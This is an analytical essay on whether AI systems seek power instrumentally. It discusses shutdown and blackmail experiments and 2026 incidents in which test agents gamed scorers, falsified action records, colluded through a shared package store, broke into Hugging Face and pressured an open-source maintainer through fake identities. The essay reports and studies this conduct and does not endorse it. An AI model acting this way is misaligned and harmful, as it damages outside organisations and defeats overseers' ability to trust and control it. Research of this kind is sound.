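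Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, applied the benchmark to OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. After the model learned to imitate example answers, 25% of its responses counted as instrumental. The share rose to 38% after training on people's or other systems' preferences between answers, and to 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. By the end of reinforcement learning, it had fallen to 12%. In preliminary results for a larger version, the share also fell, from 36% before reinforcement learning to 22% after.

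These results count against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always produces more instrumental behaviour. But they depend heavily on the judge, as a second judge agreed with the first on 88% of responses from the final version and only 55% at the peak. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If later versions reasoned for longer, the limit may have cut off more of their answers. This kind of training also mostly rewards correct solutions to self-contained problems, where power is no use. Training on long tasks that involve money, computers and other people could have a different effect.

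### Telling the explanations apart

*Agentic Misalignment* and the shutdown tests show that a model will sometimes protect itself, but *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating models' motives, argues that concerning behaviour is not enough to establish misalignment. The main explanations predict different behaviour once survival stops being useful for the task:

| Explanation | If a better system will take over the task | If the task is already complete |
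|---|---|---|
| The model reasons about how to get the task done | It accepts shutdown | It accepts shutdown |
| Training has given it a habit of finishing tasks itself | It tries to keep working | It accepts shutdown |
| It values survival for its own sake | It resists | It resists |
| It is playing a character | It does what the character would do | It does what the character would do |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's final version tests the situation in the last column, and all three models accepted shutdown. This counts against a strong desire to survive, but it doesn't distinguish reasoning about the task from a habit of finishing it. The blackmail scenario without a goal conflict comes close to testing the middle column, and most models resisted in that version. Repeating it with the same incentives but without the affair, and with good evidence that the replacement is as reliable as described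 in the emails, would be much more informative. If the models stopped resisting once the affair was removed, role-play would be the best explanation.

Testing convergence also requires many different tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026) provides part of such a test. It inserts shutdown requests at random points in existing coding work, using six shutdown scenarios and seven models. Researchers could add tasks in other fields and, for each task, compare how models respond to a shutdown that would ruin the work and one that would help it. If a model resisted the harmful shutdowns across most of these tasks and accepted the helpful ones, neither habit nor valuing survival for its own sake would explain the pattern well.

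## Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their tasks

Researchers who test models for self-preservation write the scenarios themselves, so their results may partly reflect how they designed them. This objection applies less to three cases that came to light in July and August 2026. In each, AI agents taking tests of their hacking ability attacked, or tried to attack, real organisations outside the test. The testers were measuring the agents' skill and had not set out to tempt them into attacking outsiders.

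### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent had to use a specified security flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data proving it had got in. The agents were told that any other approach would fail. They were meant to work separately, without internet access. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking in its products.

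The fullest accounts of what followed are METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a technical report from OpenAI, both published on 26 August. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

The tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible because the specified flaw gives no way to reach the flag. Agents given such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198.

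Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the calculated flag and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and some learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions.

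They also looked for information about how the scorer worked, which led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents gained control of some of the company's servers and went on to copy private data and code. About 700 agents had taken part by the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

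METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to understand the scorer more than to steal answers. It had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. In both accounts, the agents sought access to Hugging Face to help them pass.

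### The disclosures by Anthropic and UK AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, in incidents going back to April. PBS reports that each model had to find a flag hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario, and that the models broke in using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had meant to cut the tests off from the internet but had misconfigured them. The models lacked the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products, but Anthropic says they had their usual safety training.

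The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to see what they can do. In 122 attempts at two hacking challenges in late July, the institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

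*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. According to the institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, the attempts failed and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

### Whose goals the agents were pursuing

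The testers assigned the tasks in all three cases, but the agents may not have been pursuing them as assigned. OpenAI had asked for a working attack through a specified flaw. Many of its agents concluded that this was impossible and tried to get a passing score anyway. A passing score is closer to being an agent's own goal than the assigned task is, because the agent could pursue it again in its next test.

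Training probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to break into parts of the computer system unrelated to the task had both become more common over the training runs behind the research model that carried out most of the attack. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website didn't let it set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward.

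A model trained in this way might learn to work out what access it needs, or just to take whatever access it can get when it is stuck. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help, but hoped to find something useful there. That looks like habit, but it is also reasonable for an agent that doesn't know what it will need.

Some agents were also motivated to help other agents, though their instructions didn't call for it. METR identified this motive in 21 of the 100 cases. One agent noted that its task did not tell it to help anyone, but worried that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, and this behavior may have carried over to a situation where nobody had asked for it.

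The Anthropic cases are weaker evidence of misaligned goals. The models had been told that the scenario was fictional, so a model could have attacked a real company believing it was part of the exercise. Carlsmith's definition of misalignment excludes harm caused by a factual mistake. But this explanation may not cover every case, because *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

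Out-Law notes that UK AISI had also not explicitly told its agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. A misunderstanding could therefore explain why an agent contacted the maintainer, a stranger, at all. It explains less well why the agent would invent people to pressure the maintainer, unless the agent thought the maintainer was part of the test.

### Signs of self-preservation or a wider interest in power

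METR does not describe any agent trying to avoid being switched off. This is weak evidence that none did, because METR searched the agents' records twelve times but never for self-preservation. Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed only attacks on outside systems, which don't show whether the agents cared about their own survival.

Some of OpenAI's agents acted against their own interests by volunteering for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of success, such as disabling the software they were supposed to attack, so that other agents could learn from the result. One agent hesitated because it still had a large budget left. Others urged it to go ahead, and it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent withdrew from a similar experiment because it thought the risk to its own task was too high.

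This fits the idea that survival is useful only as a means, since Omohundro's chess robot would have no reason to stay switched on if it could never play again. But the robot would also have no reason to help other robots win. To explain why the agents volunteered, we have to suppose that they also had the group's success as a goal, or had learned to go along with requests from other agents.

There is more evidence of interest in power. Agents collected credentials they had no immediate use for, and some said they wanted to increase what the whole group could do. They gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store, and on 19 July agents in later test runs took control of other parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

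However, the agents don't seem to have valued control for its own sake. Their activity at Hugging Face fell partly because they found little there about the scorer. One agent had a key that would have let it delete or restart the company's machines, but held back because of the ethical risks. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulative. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, some of the remaining agents just reported this or waited. The agents that had coordinated the attack had stopped running by then, so we don't know whether they would have given up as easily.

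### How many agents stayed within their tasks

| Tester | Total | How many exceeded their task | Main difficulty in interpreting the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tens of thousands of agents | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack | Many agents never found the board |
| UK AISI | 122 runs | 10 runs | The total combines several models |
| Anthropic | 141,006 runs | 6 runs, 4 of them against the same organisation | Many runs may have had no internet access |

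The Anthropic figures quoted by Willison (2026) come to about one run in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at UK AISI. The lower rate doesn't show that the agents in Anthropic's tests behaved better, because an agent without internet access can't attack a real company, however willing it might be. We would need to know how many of the 141,006 runs gave the agent an opportunity to do so.

The same problem affects the OpenAI case. Only a small share of all the agents joined the attack, but METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began took part. One agent refused because it recognised the activity as malicious. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

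These 533 agents were not a random sample, because many had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. They could also see hundreds of others taking part, so their decisions were not independent. Because METR examined only agents that had used the board, its figures don't show how many agents faced an impossible task, had a chance to cheat, and gave up instead. That number would be better evidence of how common the tendency is than the number of agents that attacked.

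### Whether the agents were just trying to finish a task

In late July, before METR published its findings, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI's models were just completing a task and might not have considered their behaviour cheating. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR's evidence contradicts part of this account. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

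The rest of the account is plausible. In an essay from Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". A commenter on the essay suggests that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This is a good argument against attributing malice or secret ambitions to the agents, but it is no objection to the convergence thesis, which predicts that agents will seek such means without malice.

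A more serious objection is that the tests were unusual. Agents were told to hack without some of the usual safeguards, and OpenAI's tests included impossible tasks for an exceptionally persistent model. Agents told to hack will find hacking useful, which is little evidence about agents that book flights or write reports. OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in the company's products. The result is preliminary and comes from a company with an interest in reassuring its customers, but it suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting.

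Some of OpenAI's evidence from training, however, suggests that different tasks lead to similar means. In May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet could not open the files it needed, so it tried to break through the software store to the internet. Another needed a protein database and left a message asking other agents for it. Neither task involved hacking, yet both agents turned to unauthorised access or communication when they got stuck. This is weaker evidence that different final goals lead to similar means, because the agents may all have been pursuing a high score.

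### What the cases imply for Goal Pursuit

The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that some real agents pursue generally useful things, as Goal Pursuit predicts, even when they recognise that they are exceeding their task. No researcher designed the situation to provoke this behaviour, so the case is also evidence that it happens outside contrived blackmail scenarios.

The cases provide much less evidence about whether a wide range of agents would do so. They became public because they were alarming, and nobody issues an incident report when an agent stops at an obstacle. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. A longer list makes it less likely that each failure was a freak accident, but it doesn't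 show how often such failures occur. The three cases are also not independent confirmations, because the systems involved are closely related. All the models came from two companies, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 each appear in two of the cases.

The cause is also uncertain. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse most of the records, and found that its analysis often took the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They could not test whether it would still look for a way into Hugging Face if they gave it a solvable task, removed the other agents or changed its goal.

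## Expert opinion on whether the theses need further analysis

The main surveys of AI researchers show what they thought of some of the claims behind the argument from power-seeking, and how few of them knew the philosophers' names for those claims. The surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so they can't show whether the break-in at Hugging Face changed anyone's mind.

### Knowing the term and accepting the claim

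In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to explain why estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, differ so much. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Fewer than a dozen were AI safety researchers, and most of these came from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

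Respondents rated how well they knew certain terms, on a scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". For instrumental convergence, 63% had at most heard of the term, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. The abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term, which is too low.

People who don't know a term may still accept the claim it stands for. When Field asked whether "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", 51% agreed. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of them agreed with this statement while barely knowing the term.

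But someone could agree with the statement without accepting the instrumental convergence thesis, since a drive that emerges spontaneously may not be a means to anything else.

Field's respondents also rated several related statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average among academics | Average among safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
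| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |

The safety researchers expected drives for self-preservation only slightly more than the academics did. The two groups differed much more on whether people could switch the systems off and how serious the risks are. The averages are rough because there were so few safety researchers, but they suggest that the groups disagree less about Goal Pursuit than about whether it would end in catastrophe.

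Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the literature, since people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

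His own experiment gives the explanation little support. He randomly assigned each respondent a short text, such as a passage by Stuart Russell or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk, and their opinions hardly changed whichever text they read. One short text is a weak test, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey, but the result gives no reason to expect that explaining the theses would persuade many sceptics.

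### Russell's argument in the AI Impacts surveys

Survey researchers can avoid unfamiliar terms by describing an idea before asking about it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), for instance, described AI safety in broad terms to machine-learning researchers, and 68% of them wanted the field to give it higher priority.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* belongs to a series of surveys that have presented AI researchers with an argument of Russell's. The first edition, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), included an excerpt from it. In the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15%, AI Impacts summarized his claim that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" and asked whether this points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today,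 and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 41% of respondents called the alignment problem very important and 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. These answers are consistent, since someone can consider a problem important and still think it is too early to make progress on it.

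The 54% who considered the problem important did not necessarily endorse the convergence thesis. The tomato-watering agent that put a bucket over its head did exactly what its designers had asked for, without seeking power. A researcher thinking of such cases could agree with Russell and still doubt that advanced systems will try to take control.

AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, again about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after people invited by mistake were removed. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. Powerful AI with badly set goals was a substantial or extreme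 concern for 46% of respondents, compared with 83% for the spread of false information.

The low response rates could have biased the results toward concern if worried researchers were more likely to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much the choice of respondents can matter. Before an event at Harvard, audience members gave an average probability of 50.5% on a version of the extinction question, while AI researchers in 2023 had given 16.2%. The wording and timing also differed, so selection may not explain the whole gap. Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which could bias it in the other direction.

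### Whether the remaining work lies elsewhere

None of these results shows whether further analysis of the theses would be worth the effort. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the case for danger is already strong enough to act on. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*, their book's main claims are that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that engineers can't read the plans of a neural network they have grown rather than designed, and that the goals specified in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself.

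If they are right, the urgent task is to stop companies from building such systems, and refining the theses would be a distraction. Yudkowsky has proposed air strikes on data centres in countries that break limits on computing power.

But the theses don't settle their claim about goals. Omohundro and Bostrom predict that a system able to rewrite itself will protect its goals, so if training had given it the goals its developers specified, it would have a reason to keep them. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that training probably gives it different goals, as happened with the agent that collected keys. This is plausible, but it would mean that the danger depends mainly on which goals training produces, and that a system's ability to rewrite itself adds less to the argument than the summary suggests.

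People can also be very worried about AI without treating the theses as settled. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Christiano's estimate of the probability of doom at about 50%, yet he objects to people who are 99% confident in the orthogonality thesis. If Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to accept drastic measures, they have to persuade people who reject one of the theses, which is a practical reason to improve the arguments.

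### Whether to drop the theses

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of these fears, puts the probability of doom at zero, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. He has argued for years that evolution gave people the drive to dominate one another, and that a machine would not have this drive unless someone built it in.

LeCun's argument is a good reply to anyone who expects intelligent machines to value power for its own sake, but it doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot values staying on only as a means to its goal. To reject the convergence thesis, LeCun would also have to show that AI systems won't have goals that make power useful, or that other goals will outweigh its usefulness. Showing either would require the kind of analysis that the theses supposedly don't deserve.

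*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) criticizes the alignment literature for not specifying which systems its warnings apply to. It calls a theory without such boundaries "inevitably vacuous". The paper defines the problem more narrowly and proves that most machine-learning algorithms then in use don't have it. The demand for boundaries is reasonable, but meeting it requires better theory. The proof also reveals little about today's AI unless its assumptions hold for language agents trained on long tasks.

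Some practitioners deny that AI has goals at all. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". This may be true of a model on its own, but it is a poor basis for predicting how a system that combines a model with an objective and tools will behave. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days looking for ways to pass their tests, whether or not they had motives of their own.

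Other critics object to the attention the theses receive. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the view that speculation about the future distracts society from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and threats to privacy. This argument about priorities would be stronger if the theses turned out to be false, so critics who make it could benefit from careful analysis of them. Thorstad similarly suggests that doubts about existential risk from AI make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

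### Whether experiments have overtaken the theses

Field quotes the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes two approaches to AI safety. An engineer starts with problems that existing systems have, including small ones that will probably get worse. A philosopher thinks about the limiting case of very advanced systems, and accepts thought experiments that would be implausible for any current system. Many AI researchers prefer the engineer's approach. Vael Gates interviewed about 100 of them in 2022 and found that they preferred technical to philosophical material.

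An engineer might now say that the theses were useful when there was nothing to test, and that experiments have since replaced them. Turner has moved toward this view since proving his theorems. Gallow's call for empirical work also fits it, although he reached that conclusion through philosophical analysis.

There are good reasons for this view. No theorem predicted that a clearer instruction would make Gemini accept shutdown every time, or that training a model on insecure code would bring out a villainous persona. Testing is a better way than theory to find out what a particular model will do in the near future.

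Researchers needed concepts from the theoretical debate to interpret their experimental results. To make sense of the shutdown tests, for example, they had to distinguish self-preservation from a drive to finish tasks. Researchers also can't safely give a system a real chance to take control of the world, so they have to predict what it would do by extrapolating from how it responds to smaller temptations. This requires a theory of which problems will grow as systems become more capable.

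### What remains unfinished

Thorstad and Tarsney believe the theses matter and need more work. Thorstad's first concern is that writers rarely explain what they mean by power. Bales distinguishes three senses in which AI might disempower humanity, and argues that many such outcomes could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Turner's theorems use none of these senses, so anyone who argues that AI will seek power and that this would be a catastrophe has to show that both claims are about the same kind of power.

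Thorstad also doubts that anyone can reach an alarming conclusion while assuming almost nothing about the agents. Sharadin reached a similar view about the pursuit of resources. A defender of the argument would have to add assumptions about how a system works, how well it can learn values, and what its training contains. This would make the argument less general but easier to test.

Tarsney, who set out to make the convergence claim more precise, also distinguishes several ways in which a superhuman agent that wanted power might cause a catastrophe. Its success might leave humanity without power, which might itself be catastrophic. It might use its power to achieve a terrible final goal, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might harm people while seeking power, for example by killing anyone who could threaten it later. A safeguard against one of these might not prevent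 the others. For instance, an agent with a harmless final goal could still use catastrophic means to achieve it.

Thorstad cites the 2024 survey article by Bales, William D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini for the view that the argument from power-seeking is one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI. The other is the singularity hypothesis, on which AI systems rapidly improve themselves until they far surpass humans. If the argument from power-seeking has a gap, people on both sides of the debate have reason to find out whether anyone can fill it.

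Some people outside philosophy see a similar gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes an AI-generated summary of comments about AI systems pursuing their own goals. One expert said that "we have no unified theory" for understanding how such goals emerge or what to do about them.

A sceptic could answer that philosophers nearly always find that more philosophy is necessary, and that the debate could continue long after it stops being useful. This is a fair objection to analysis that would not change any prediction or decision. But some analysis does affect predictions, such as Tarsney's proof that no measure of power can rank every choice.

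### How strong an argument policy needs

Thorstad thinks that the "unprecedented level of international concern" about existential risk from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument. His examples include the summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, and the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute, a charity, received for work on such risks. He also mentions SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the California legislature passed in 2024 and the state's governor then vetoed. He concludes that people who want this level of attention urgently need to support their concerns better, though he doesn't say that governments should do nothing until philosophers agree.

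One reply is that waiting for a settled argument is itself a risk, which is roughly the view of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to International Business Times, he called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade a reasonable estimate, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it and that we should obviously be cautious. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, has warned that AI may not leave us the decades to respond that climate change did.

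An inconclusive argument can still justify a precaution. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a safety rule costs 1 unit and a catastrophe would cost 10,000. If the argument from power-seeking is sound, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 10 units. If it is unsound, the rule achieves nothing. With a one-in-five chance that the argument is sound, the expected benefit is 2 units, so the rule is worth its cost. With a one-in-twenty chance, the expected benefit is half a unit, which is less than the rule costs.

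Hinton and Bengio are therefore right that governments need not wait for certainty. But the example also supports Thorstad, because whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how likely the argument is to be sound. We can't derive that probability from ignorance, and someone who picked an arbitrary figure could justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined disaster.

Some measures also need a stronger argument than others. Testers don't need the convergence thesis to justify cutting hacking tests off from the internet, because agents have already broken into real companies during such tests. Air strikes on data centres could start a war, so a government would need far stronger grounds for them, and the case would depend heavily on claims about the goals of future AI systems.
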